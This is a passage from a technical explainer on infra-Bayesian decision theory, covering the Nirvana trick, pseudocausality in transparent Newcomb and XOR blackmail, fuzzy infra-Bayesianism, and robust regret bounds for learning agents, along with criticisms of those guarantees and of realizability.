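The Nirvana trick fails when a false prediction keeps the agent out of the only situation in which it would contradict that prediction. In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are clear, so the agent sees whether the second box contains 10 before it chooses. The predictor fills this box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. A policy now has to cover both possibilities:

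| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Reward if the prediction is correct | Guaranteed by the Nirvana trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 10 | 1 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1 | 1 |

An agent with the policy in the second row would earn 10 from a perfect predictor. But Murphy can choose the environment with the built-in policy "always two-box". In that environment the second box is empty, so the agent takes both boxes and earns 1, just as the built-in policy prescribes. The prediction was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees a full box, so it never reaches Nirvana. The policies in the second and fourth rows therefore both guarantee 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would earn 10 from a perfect predictor.

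Appel and Kosoy call the condition that fails here pseudocausality. Suppose a hypothesis allows some distribution over histories under one policy, and a second policy acts the same way in every history to which the distribution gives positive probability. A pseudocausal hypothesis then also allows that distribution under the second policy. In transparent Newcomb, "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is possible for an agent that always two-boxes. The agent in the second row also takes both when the box is empty, so the condition makes this history possible for it too, although a perfect predictor would never let it happen.

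Newcomb's original problem, counterfactual mugging and Death in Damascus are all pseudocausal. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses a city to hide in, and Death waits in the city he expects the traveller to choose. *Belief functions and decision theory* offers the rule of thumb that perfect predictors cause difficulty when the agent has to make a good situation worse to let it arise, but not when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it. In the first case, a false prediction can keep the agent out of the good situation.

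In a variant of the transparent problem, the predictor leaves the second box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty, even though taking only an empty box earns nothing. An agent with this policy finds the box full and earns 11. If the predictor wrongly left the box empty, the agent would contradict the prediction by taking only that box. Murphy therefore cannot use the false prediction, so the trick works in this variant.

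Small errors by the predictor also restore pseudocausality. Suppose the predictor in the first version of transparent Newcomb fills or empties the box wrongly 1% of the time. If Murphy falsely builds in "always two-box", the agent in the second row of the table still has a 1% chance of seeing a full box, taking only that box and reaching Nirvana. If the reward in Nirvana is infinite, that chance is enough to deter Murphy. The agent's policy is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, while always two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1.

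It would be unwise to dismiss the case of a perfect predictor. Defenders are right that few real predictors are infallible, but a computer that runs an exact copy of a deterministic program comes close. Appel suggests three ways to handle this case. The first is for the agent to explore sometimes by doing the opposite of what it intends, with the predictor adjusting the box to match, so that every false prediction has some chance of being exposed. The second is to treat an apparently impossible contradiction as having an infinitely small probability, which still deters Murphy if the reward in Nirvana is infinite. The third is to assign a set of outcomes directly to each policy instead of representing the problem as a set of ordinary environments. The theorem about updateless decision theory uses this third approach, so it covers perfect transparent Newcomb.

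### Contradictions as missing probability

In December 2025, Gelb published *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, which replaces Nirvana with missing probability. The basic object is a contribution, a list of probabilities that may add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the probability of a logical contradiction. Gelb scores outcomes with losses between 0 and 1, where 0 is best, and Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss. Missing probability adds nothing to the loss, so Murphy gains nothing from a contradiction.

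A hypothesis assigns to each policy a closed convex set of contributions that also includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. Gelb calls these sets fuzzy because a distribution can belong to one partially. A distribution belongs to degree 0.7 if 0.7 is the largest factor by which we can multiply its probabilities and get a member of the set. In the terms of the previous section, a contribution is an a-measure whose scale and offset add to 1, with the missing probability as the offset. Using contributions is therefore a form of the Nirvana trick with a finite reward.

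In Gelb's model of repeated play, Murphy can choose any new prediction of the agent's policy at the start of each episode, and a hidden state records the prediction. While the agent acts as predicted, the rules of the problem determine the probabilities of the next observation. If the agent departs from the prediction, all the probability on that branch drops to zero.

Gelb applies this to XOR blackmail, a problem that evidential decision theorists get wrong. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner. He sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't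 protect the house, and only ensures that the letters arrive when there are no termites.

The expected losses, in dollars, are:

| Owner's policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 | 0 | 10,990 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | 10,000 |

The zero in the first row comes from a contradiction. If the predictor expects refusal, the letter arrives only when there are termites. An owner who pays then contradicts the prediction, and the million-dollar loss disappears along with its probability. Murphy therefore predicts payment correctly, and the infra-Bayesian owner does better by refusing. The three theories compare as follows:

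| Problem | Policy with the highest expected reward | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The second column uses the updateless standard, under which policies are judged from before the game starts. A causal decision theorist can reject that standard and say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational choices. The table shows that infra-Bayesian agents meet the standard in these cases, but not that the standard is right.

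Newcomb's problem is also weaker evidence for the theory than its fame suggests. Gelb notes that the hypothesis for the original problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. An ordinary learner that played repeatedly and tried both actions could therefore learn to one-box. XOR blackmail is a better test because such a learner would probably learn to pay. It would find that, after a letter, paying always costs $1,000 and refusing always goes with a million dollars of damage.

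The fuzzy version still fails on perfect transparent Newcomb. Whatever its policy, the agent learns to expect an empty box, and it can achieve low regret under its hypothesis regardless of what it would do with a full one. If the predictor sometimes fills the box despite expecting the agent to two-box, repetition solves the problem. In a single episode, a small chance of contradiction only slightly reduces the expected loss Murphy can inflict, so he may still choose the false prediction. But in a repeated game, one contradiction removes the probability of the entire sequence of episodes. If the agent has a 1% chance of contradicting the false prediction in each episode, less than 1% of the probability remains after 500 episodes. Over a long enough game, Murphy does better to predict correctly nearly all the time, and the agent's best policy is to one-box on seeing a full box.

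Gelb proves a general result using a new definition of pseudocausality, which applies to a problem and its losses rather than to a hypothesis. A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy P such that any policy Q is equally good if it differs from P only in situations that never arise under Q. Perfect transparent Newcomb fails this condition. "Always two-box" differs from "one-box if full, two-box if empty" only when the box is full, and an agent that always two-boxes never sees a full box, yet it earns less. When the condition holds, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee under the hypothesis approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem as the agent becomes more patient. Policies that are optimal for the hypothesis in this limit are therefore also optimal for the problem.

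A commenter under Gelb's post noted that contributions correspond exactly to the weighted probability distributions that Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung had already studied. The reply was that Halpern and Leung's agents minimise their largest weighted regret, whereas infra-Bayesian agents maximise their worst-case reward. According to the reply, minimising regret combines poorly with learning. The nearest successful example of combining the two is the adversarial bandit, and the approach becomes statistically intractable once actions affect later states.

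### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

A sceptic might say that the Nirvana trick is only a disguised form of a familiar assumption, that the prediction is never wrong. An evidential decision theorist who makes this assumption also values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 1, without using Murphy or Nirvana.

The sceptic is right that the infra-Bayesian and evidential calculations are the same for Newcomb's problem, but they differ when the agent observes something before it acts. After heads in counterfactual mugging, an evidential decision theorist conditions on heads and compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. It refuses even if it is certain that the predictor is never wrong, because conditioning on heads has removed the tails branch from the calculation. The infra-Bayesian agent still counts that branch, so it pays. The two theories also disagree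 about XOR blackmail, even when both agents are certain that the blackmailer predicts correctly.

The sceptic can instead defend an evidential agent that chooses a whole policy before observing anything. Like the infra-Bayesian agent, this agent pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. In perfect transparent Newcomb, it does better than an agent that relies on the Nirvana trick. If it gives no credence to wrong predictions of its policy, it expects 10 from a policy of one-boxing when it sees a full box. The Nirvana trick guarantees only 1, because it excludes only the wrong predictions that the agent has a chance to contradict.

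A Bayesian could get the same answers to these puzzles by adopting hypotheses that take a whole policy as input and choosing a policy in advance, but it would still need a complete and true hypothesis about everything else in the world. The best defence of infra-Bayesianism is therefore that its agent can combine a constraint such as "the predictor's forecast of me is correct" with Knightian uncertainty about the rest, and use the same maximin rule for both. For pseudocausal problems, it can also do this with sets of ordinary environments.

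## What infra-Bayesian agents are guaranteed to achieve

An agent that knew which of its partial hypotheses was true could follow the maximin policy for that hypothesis from the first round. The main theorems of infra-Bayesianism bound how much reward an agent loses when it starts with a class of partial hypotheses and has to learn which ones it can rely on.

### Robust regret

In the simplest setting, the agent plays *N* separate rounds. In each round it picks an action, sees an observation and earns a reward between 0 and 1. A partial hypothesis H assigns a credal set to each action. An environment satisfies H if, after every history and for every action, its probabilities for the next observation lie in the set H assigns to that action. The environment may use a different member of the set in every round, and which member it uses may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

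Let v(H) be the maximin value of H, the best expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew that H held. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure a learner against this value:

robust regret = N × v(H) − the expected total reward in the worst environment that satisfies H

If a policy's robust regret grows more slowly than *N* for every H in the class, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least about v(H) for whichever H the environment satisfies. The environment only has to satisfy some hypothesis in the class, and does not have to be in the class itself.

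Suppose the casino owner swaps a 30% arm and a 70% arm on his own schedule, and the agent can pull left, pull right, or toss a fair coin to choose. The hypothesis "the two payout rates always add up to 1" is true on any schedule, and it implies that choosing by coin toss wins half the time. An agent with low robust regret therefore averages at least about 0.5 coins a round, even if no hypothesis in its class describes the schedule.

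An environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once. The guarantee holds for each of them, so the agent is guaranteed roughly the highest value among the true hypotheses in its class. If the owner never swaps the arms and the left one pays 70%, the hypothesis "left pays at least 60%" is also true. An agent with that hypothesis in its class is guaranteed about 0.6.

### A proof for finitely many hypotheses

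Suppose the class contains *K* partial hypotheses. For each one, the agent works out the maximin value v and an action that guarantees it. It then plays as follows:

1. Among the hypotheses it has not yet dropped, it takes the one with the highest value and plays that hypothesis's maximin action.
2. It adds up the rewards it has earned while following this hypothesis. If the total after *n* rounds is below nv − √(n ln N), it drops the hypothesis for good.

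We first show that the agent will probably keep a true hypothesis H\*, with value v\*. Whenever the agent plays the maximin action of H\*, its expected reward is at least v\*, whatever has happened before, so its total reward over *n* such rounds can fall below nv\* only by chance. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on such shortfalls that does not require independent rounds, the probability of a shortfall greater than *t* is at most e^(−2t²/n). For t = √(n ln N), that is 1/N². The agent applies the test at most *N* times, so it drops H\* with a probability of at most 1/N. Dropping H\* adds at most *N* to the regret, so this possibility adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

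While H\* survives, every hypothesis the agent follows has a value of at least v\*. A hypothesis that it follows for n_k rounds passes the test in all of them except perhaps the last, so the rewards from those rounds fall short of n_k × v\* by at most √(n_k ln N) + 1. These shortfalls have to be added up over the *K* hypotheses. Since the numbers n_k add up to *N*, the sum of their square roots is largest when each is N/K, and it then equals √(KN). Therefore

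robust regret ≤ √(K N ln N) + K + 1

With ten hypotheses, this is about 0.1 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.012 a round over a million.

The agent may never find out which hypothesis is true, and it doesn't need to. A false hypothesis does no harm as long as the action it recommends earns enough, and the test limits the loss when the action earns too little. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and a hypothesis with a value of 0.7 recommends an arm that really pays 0.3. The agent drops the hypothesis after about 58 rounds, having lost about 12 coins compared with a true hypothesis whose value is 0.5. Murphy could pay generously at first to keep the agent following a bad hypothesis, but those coins count towards the agent's total.

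When there are only a few actions, older methods give a similar guarantee. The adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3 earns nearly as much reward as the best single action would have earned. If a hypothesis is true, its maximin action would have earned at least the hypothesis's maximin value on average, so Exp3 has low robust regret without using any hypotheses. Kosoy accepts that adversarial bandit algorithms cover this case. To be worthwhile, the new theory has to improve on them where there are too many actions to try one by one, or where actions affect later rounds.

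### Infinitely many actions

Kosoy's 2024 thesis handles infinite sets of actions by assuming the hypotheses depend on the action in a regular way. Each hypothesis is a vector of unknown numbers. For each action, these numbers determine linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, and Murphy controls whatever the equations leave undetermined. An outcome can include more than the reward, such as the number of cars on each road.

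Her traffic-light problem shows what an agent can learn. In the earlier version, the agent knew the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the crossing road. Now suppose it knows that the crossing road carries 400 trips a day on average, but not how many leisure trips there are or how they divide between the beach and the cinema.

Keep each light on a 60-second cycle, and let the leisure roads have a red light for *m* seconds of it. A leisure driver meets a red light with probability m/60 and then waits m/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is m²/120. A driver on the crossing road passes two lights and expects to wait (60 − m)²/120 at each. As before, the maximin setting treats the two leisure roads equally, since Murphy would otherwise send everyone to the road with the longer red time. With *L* leisure trips and *c* crossing trips, the best length is m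 = 120c/(L + 2c), which gives:

| Leisure trips a day | Best red time for the leisure roads | Expected total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48 seconds | 80 minutes |
| 400 | 40 seconds | 133 minutes |
| 800 | 30 seconds | 200 minutes |

An agent that followed the hypothesis with the highest value would start by assuming 200 trips and set the red lights to 48 seconds. If there are really 800 trips, drivers wait a total of 272 minutes a day instead of 200. But the agent soon learns from the traffic counts that the two leisure roads together average 800 trips, however much the split between them varies. It can then discard the 200-trip hypothesis and shorten the red lights.

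Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), does this in general. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible, picks the one with the highest maximin value, and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's maximin action. It stops when the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially, discards the hypotheses that don't fit the average, and picks again. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what Murphy will do under it. It has to average outcomes because the equations constrain only the expected outcome, and Murphy can vary the individual outcomes.

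Her main theorem, Theorem 6.1, bounds the robust regret of IUCB. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with *N*, the bound is of the order

(R / S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N

D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes. The other two parameters are less familiar:

- **S** is the sine of an angle. Picture all possible average outcomes as a solid body, and the outcomes that a hypothesis allows as a flat slice through it. If the slice meets the surface at a shallow angle, S is small, and a slight error about the hypothesis can move Murphy's worst option a long way.
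- **R** is the length of the longest hypothesis vector, on a scale set by how strongly the equations respond to outcomes. Problems with a large R include some in which most actions reveal almost nothing about which hypothesis is true.

In the earlier example of the doctor who adjusts a patient's doses without understanding symptom B, S is 1, its best possible value, and R is at most 12.

The theorem covers the traffic-light example, which fits neither of the two standard kinds of bandit. A stochastic bandit needs a fixed average reward for each timing, but the leisure traffic shifts. An adversarial linear bandit needs each day's reward to be a linear function of the timings. Kosoy allows drivers to know the timings in advance, so they might all stop going to the beach when its red light passes a certain length, which would make the reward nonlinear. The city could still run Exp3 on a grid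 of timings. But with four durations to set, as in Kosoy's full version, the simplest form of this approach has a regret bound of order N^(5/6) instead of √N.

Regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to ln N, if the class has a positive gap. The gap concerns pairs of hypotheses in which the second has at least as high a value as the first, but the second's maximin action is not the best one under the first. A gap of *g* means that, for this action, the outcomes the two hypotheses allow are always at least *g* apart, so an agent misled by the second hypothesis notices quickly. For repeated zero-sum games with a positive gap, ln N regret grows far more slowly than the √N regret of Exp3, but the constants in the bound are large. They include the number of move pairs raised to the power 17/3, which is more than 250,000 for a game with three moves on each side.

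The hypotheses also have to be equations. Kosoy shows that an infinite class of inequalities can be far harder to learn, even if only a few numbers describe each hypothesis. In her example with *D* dimensions, no algorithm can keep regret below the order of N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is √N for five dimensions and N^0.8 for eleven.

### Which classes can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy look for a single quantity that shows whether any algorithm can learn a given class. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. In each round, the agent has an estimate of what every action would do. A good choice of action earns about as much as any hypothesis that fits the estimate would guarantee, or else it produces evidence that separates the hypothesis from the estimate. The coefficient measures how much the agent must lose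 when it can do neither:

dec(ε) = min over p of max over μ of E[ v(H) − reward expected under the estimate ]

subject to E[ D²(estimate → H) ] ≤ ε²

The agent picks *p*, a probability distribution over actions. An adversary then picks μ, a set of weights on the hypotheses that add up to at most 1. The distance D from the estimate to a hypothesis H is zero if the estimate lies inside the credal set of H. For example, an estimate of 0.5 has distance zero from the hypothesis "between 0.3 and 0.7", because an environment that satisfies the hypothesis could match the estimate exactly. The full coefficient takes the worst case over all estimates.

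The algorithm chooses the *p* that achieves the minimum in each round. Its guarantee is

robust regret ≤ 2N × dec(ε) + α + 2Nδ, with ε = √(β/N)

where β limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates, α limits the total amount by which they overstate the rewards, and δ is the probability that either limit fails.

Ordinary learning theory doesn't need a separate α, because accurate estimates can't overstate rewards by much. With credal sets, an estimate can fit a true hypothesis perfectly and still be much too high. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. An agent that keeps estimating 0.9 overstates the reward, but its estimate still fits the hypothesis.

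The estimates come from a betting market, like the one in Kosoy's 2017 work on forecasting. The market has one bettor for each hypothesis and a pessimistic bettor who profits if the estimates overstate the rewards. The algorithm sets its estimates so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, which keeps both kinds of error small. For a finite class of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ). Doubling N adds about 0.7 to this bound, whereas in the elimination proof it multiplied the main term by 1.4.

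If the coefficient shrinks like some power of ε, and good enough estimates are available, the regret is at most of order N^q for some q below 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a bound. The exact rate is less certain because the upper and lower bounds can differ. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound is of order N^(3/4), not counting regret from estimation, and the lower bound is of order N^(1/2).

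Applied to the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, the method gives a better bound than IUCB. The table shows the power to which each parameter appears when the bound is proportional to √N:

| Parameter | Kosoy, upper bound | Appel and Kosoy, upper bound | Smallest power possible, from Kosoy's lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_Z | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D_W | 5/6 | 1/2 | unknown |
| 1/S | 1 | 1 | about 1/2 |
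| R | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space is now optimal, and it is the same as for ordinary linear bandits.

### Actions with lasting effects

So far each round has started afresh. Appel and Kosoy also treat robust Markov decision processes, in which a state and an action determine a credal set for the next state and reward. Their agent does not know these sets in advance. It plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each, with *S* states (*S* does not mean the sine here) and *A* actions, and returns to the same starting state after every episode. One of their motivating examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may react to what it did last week.

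They treat the choice of a policy for a whole episode as a single action, and obtain a regret of order

H × √(S³ A T)

up to logarithmic factors. Yi Tian and colleagues had studied the same problem in 2020 as a game against an unknown opponent, with a bound that grows like T^(2/3). The new bound is better for long runs, but the runs have to be very long. If we put the two on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes the smaller one only when *T* exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its growth in *T*.

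Real agents usually can't reset the world. The fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* sets out hypotheses, which Gelb calls crisp supra-Markov decision processes, for worlds that continue without resets. "Crisp" means that the sets contain ordinary probability distributions. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* had described a version with hidden states under an earlier name. It also reported, without a proof, Kosoy's theorem that a class of these hidden-state hypotheses is learnable if each has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does.

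The condition on Murphy is strict. Suppose a delivery robot has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 of getting through a door on each attempt, depending on how crowded the corridor is. The robot will eventually get through, whatever probabilities Murphy picks from that range. If the range starts at 0 instead, Murphy can keep the robot in one room forever, and the theorem does not apply. The condition also excludes traps.

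The theorem shows that regret per round goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, but not how fast. The agent does not need a special algorithm to achieve this. The earlier argument about Bayes-optimal policies also applies to partial hypotheses, so policies that maximise the weighted average of worst cases learn any countable, learnable class in which every hypothesis has a nonzero weight. They may take much longer to learn hypotheses with little weight.

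### A weaker benchmark

When rounds are separate, low robust regret is easier to achieve than low adversarial bandit regret. Suppose one arm has a fixed 50% chance of paying out, and the owner can set a second arm's chance anywhere between 30% and 70% but always leaves it at 70%. If the agent's only hypothesis is that these limits hold, its maximin value is 0.5 per round, and an agent that never tries the second arm has no robust regret. The best single arm in hindsight would have averaged 0.7 per round, and Exp3's average would approach that.

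Appel and Kosoy accept the lower standard because the higher one cannot be met once actions have lasting effects. They point to a family of robust decision processes in which regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. Foster and colleagues explain the difficulty in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022). Bandits and linear bandits remain tractable when an adversary picks the outcomes, because mixing environments from either class gives another environment in that class. Markov decision processes lack this property, and their adversarial version can be exponentially harder.

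Robust regret is sometimes the stricter standard, though. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns only 1 a round but has no regret in hindsight. Under the partial hypothesis "the opponent copies my last move", always cooperating guarantees 3 a round, so an agent that always defects has a robust regret of at least 2 a round. A hypothesis with states can represent how the agent's choices affect later rounds.

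### Foolish policies with low regret

Matolcsi concluded in 2023 that the general guarantees were "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory was a step towards better ones. He returned to the foolish policy that plays a bad action as long as the observed bits alternate between 0 and 1. If the bits carry no reward and the class includes the hypothesis that anything may happen, an agent with low robust regret can't follow this policy. Murphy could alternate the bits without increasing the agent's reward, and the agent would get nothing when it could have guaranteed itself 1 a round.

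The policy can again have low regret if the bits also affect the reward. To put numbers on Matolcsi's example, suppose the good action earns 1, the bad action earns 0, and each 0 bit earns the agent another 3. Murphy can hold the agent to 1 a round by always producing a 1. If he alternates instead, the agent takes the bad action and loses that 1, but it earns an average of 1.5 a round from the bits, so Murphy has no reason to alternate. Under hypotheses that limit how often he can produce a 1, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely. The policy therefore has low robust regret under every repeated-round hypothesis in which the bits don't depend on the agent's actions. If the bits do alternate, it earns 1.5 a round, while a sensible policy earns 2.5.

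Partial hypotheses do better on his harder sequence, which has a 1 in every position that is square-free (not divisible by a square larger than 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No ordinary finite-state hypothesis fits this sequence, but a simple partial one does: "every bit in a position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0, and the rest are open." Under this hypothesis, Murphy can hold a sensible agent to 2 a round by making all the open bits 1. An agent that plays the bad action whenever it sees the square-free sequence would earn only about 1.18, because Murphy would set a few of the open bits to 0 to produce that sequence. Its robust regret is 0.82 a round, so an agent that learns a class containing this hypothesis can't have that flaw, even though the hypothesis describes only part of the pattern.

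Matolcsi thinks the main hope of the approach is that a fairly small class of hypotheses might approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet closely enough to exclude such flaws. He doubts that theory can settle which class would do this. He also shows that the Morse-code deception can still work on an infra-Bayesian agent. If the agent gives high prior weight to hypotheses in which Murphy must send messages and keep his promises, it may obey false messages for much of its life, though that prior is as contrived as its Bayesian counterpart.

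Matolcsi's most troubling example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand but is uncertain about everything else. Suppose a burn adds a loss of 1 and the worst possible weather adds a loss of 5. In a year of sunshine, an agent that burns its hand every day still does better than its hypothesis guarantees. Murphy would never choose sunshine to bring about the burns, so the policy "touch the stove when the sun shines" has no robust regret. He concedes that the problem arises only if enough good things happen that no hypothesis in the class accounts for.

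One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be on average. Matolcsi objects that such a hypothesis must specify the period over which it averages. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will violate the hypothesis. If the period grows with the agent's patience, the class of hypotheses may stop being learnable. He imagines a stove that burns the agent for half the agent's expected lifespan and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by being burned for that long.

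In replies under the post, Kosoy grants that low robust regret does not forbid touching the stove, but argues that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. The elimination algorithm above supports her, because it drops a hypothesis only for earning too little, so good luck never makes it abandon a sound one. To rule the behaviour out, she suggested a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal for the true hypothesis when a little noise is added. She then withdrew it, because an environment can satisfy two hypotheses, one more specific than the other, for which no single policy is optimal. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich class of hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally, in case doing so has some benefit it has not yet discovered. Matolcsi accepts that agents must explore, but the agent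 in his example has already been burned many times, and he finds it strange that a change in the weather should remove the guarantee.

Later work answers part of Matolcsi's criticism. In 2023, he knew of regret bounds for repeated rounds only from an unpublished paper by Kosoy. Her thesis and the 2025 paper have since given regret rates, including for infinite sets of actions and for episodes with states. They do not remove the stove problem, because their theorems use the same robust regret and so allow an agent to waste any reward it earns above the maximin value. A class with more informative hypotheses would raise that value whenever those hypotheses were true, but the theorems do not specify which hypotheses an agent in the real world would need.

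## When the truth lies outside every set

Every guarantee in the previous section assumes that the environment satisfies at least one partial hypothesis in the agent's class. A reader of Appel and Kosoy's 2020 introduction objected in the comments that the problem of non-realizability therefore recurs at the level of partial hypotheses. If the agent's hypotheses leave out some possibilities, it can compute neither the true average case nor the true worst case. The reader concluded that the theory had simplified the problem without removing it.

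The topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* on the forum LessWrong describes the theory as an attempt to solve non-realizability. The technical papers claim less. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still assume that the learner's class contains a true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025) claim only that the realizability assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic".

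### How much easier is a partial hypothesis to satisfy?

According to the reply under the 2020 comment, a version of Solomonoff induction that could run on a real computer would be justified only if the whole universe were simple and easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian counterpart needs only some properties of the universe to be simple and easy to compute, such as "the even bits are 1", which can be true in a universe of any complexity.

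Taking this reply to its limit gives the hypothesis "anything may happen", which every environment satisfies but which is useless to the agent. The objection is therefore better stated as the claim that the truth may lie outside every set that guarantees more than the lowest possible reward.

Leaving part of the world unspecified also does not make a hypothesis's other claims less exact. The hypothesis that two arms' payout rates always add up to 1 stays true whatever schedule the casino owner uses to swap the rates, but it is false if he lowers only the better arm's rate by one percentage point. The equations in Kosoy's thesis are exact in the same way. Loosening them into inequalities would make them easier to satisfy but possibly far harder to learn.

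In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi gives an intuition for why the theory might help anyway, which is that an agent prepared for a world run by a malevolent deity should find the real world no worse. This holds only if the real world stays within the limits the hypothesis puts on Murphy. If Murphy can lower a coin's chance of heads only to 0.48, a real coin that lands heads 42% of the time, even with no malice involved, is worse than anything the agent has prepared for.

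### What a small error costs

A hypothesis that is slightly false may still be useful. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the true distribution *p* is close to some member ν of the credal set. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If it is at most ε (epsilon), then for every threshold *t*

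p(reward ≥ t) ≥ ν(reward ≥ t) − ε

The expected reward is the integral of this probability as *t* runs from 0 to 1, so

E_p[reward] ≥ E_ν[reward] − ε ≥ lower expectation − ε

An agent that makes the same choice every round therefore earns at least that choice's lower expectation minus ε per round, provided the error stays within ε in every round. With ε = 0.02, the loss over 10,000 rounds can reach 200, which happens if ν is the worst member of the set for that choice and the error moves 2% of the probability from an outcome worth 1 to an outcome worth 0. Unlike the regret from learning, this loss does not become negligible per round as the game goes on.

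ε measures the error in a single round. This matters because a bound based on the distance between distributions over whole sequences could be almost worthless even when the error in each round is small. For example, two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.50 and 0.52 are 0.02 apart on one toss. Over 10,000 tosses they usually produce totals near 5,000 and 5,200 heads, so the distributions over whole sequences are about 0.95 apart.

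The derivation also works for a Bayesian whose belief is a single distribution, so loss grows gradually with error for both kinds of agent. The advantage of credal sets is that a larger set is more likely to contain a distribution near the truth.

### Why a learner can lose more

The bound does not carry over to an agent that drops hypotheses. Take the elimination algorithm from the previous section and two hypotheses, that action A earns at least 0.5 a round and that action B earns at least 0.1. In fact A earns 0.48 on average and B earns 0.1. The agent starts with A and drops the hypothesis behind it if its total after *n* rounds falls below 0.5n − √(n ln N). A's average shortfall is 0.02n, which overtakes the allowance for bad luck when

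n = ln N / 0.02²

In a game of a million rounds, the agent switches to B at about round 34,500 and collects about 113,000 in total. It would have collected 480,000 by staying with A. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the only true hypothesis guarantees 0.1 a round and the agent gets that. In a game of only 10,000 rounds, the formula puts the switch at about round 23,000, so the agent usually keeps A. The game ends before the agent has enough evidence to reject a hypothesis that it would do better to keep.

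Making the test more lenient solves this. Suppose the agent drops a hypothesis with value *v* only when its total falls below n(v − ε) − √(n ln N). If some hypothesis is within ε of the truth, the earlier proof still goes through with one more term:

regret against the nearly true hypothesis ≤ εN + √(KN ln N) + K + 1

In the example, this is about 25,300 over a million rounds, while the original test led to a loss of about 387,000 by the same measure. But the designer has to choose ε in advance. If A really earned 0.47, an agent with an allowance of 0.02 would still reject it after roughly 140,000 rounds.

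### How wide should the set be?

An allowance for error has much the same effect as widening every credal set, and a wider set has costs of its own. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads and costs 0.45. The agent accepts if the lowest probability of heads in its set is above 0.45:

| Range for heads | Guaranteed profit from accepting | Choice | Profit per round if heads is 0.42 | Profit per round if heads is 0.50 |
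|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.03 | Accept | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.05 | Decline | 0 | 0 |

With the narrow set, the agent loses 0.03 a round if the true probability is 0.42, which is 0.06 below the set. This loss exactly matches the ε bound of 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03. With the wide set, the agent is safe but forgoes 0.05 a round if the coin is fair. No width avoids both problems, because any set that includes 0.42 makes the agent decline.

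An agent can hold both sets as separate hypotheses, but then a prior over the sets has to be chosen instead of a width. If the agent decides only once, it accepts when 0.03 times the weight on the narrow set exceeds 0.05 times the weight on the wide one, which means the narrow set's weight must be above 0.625.

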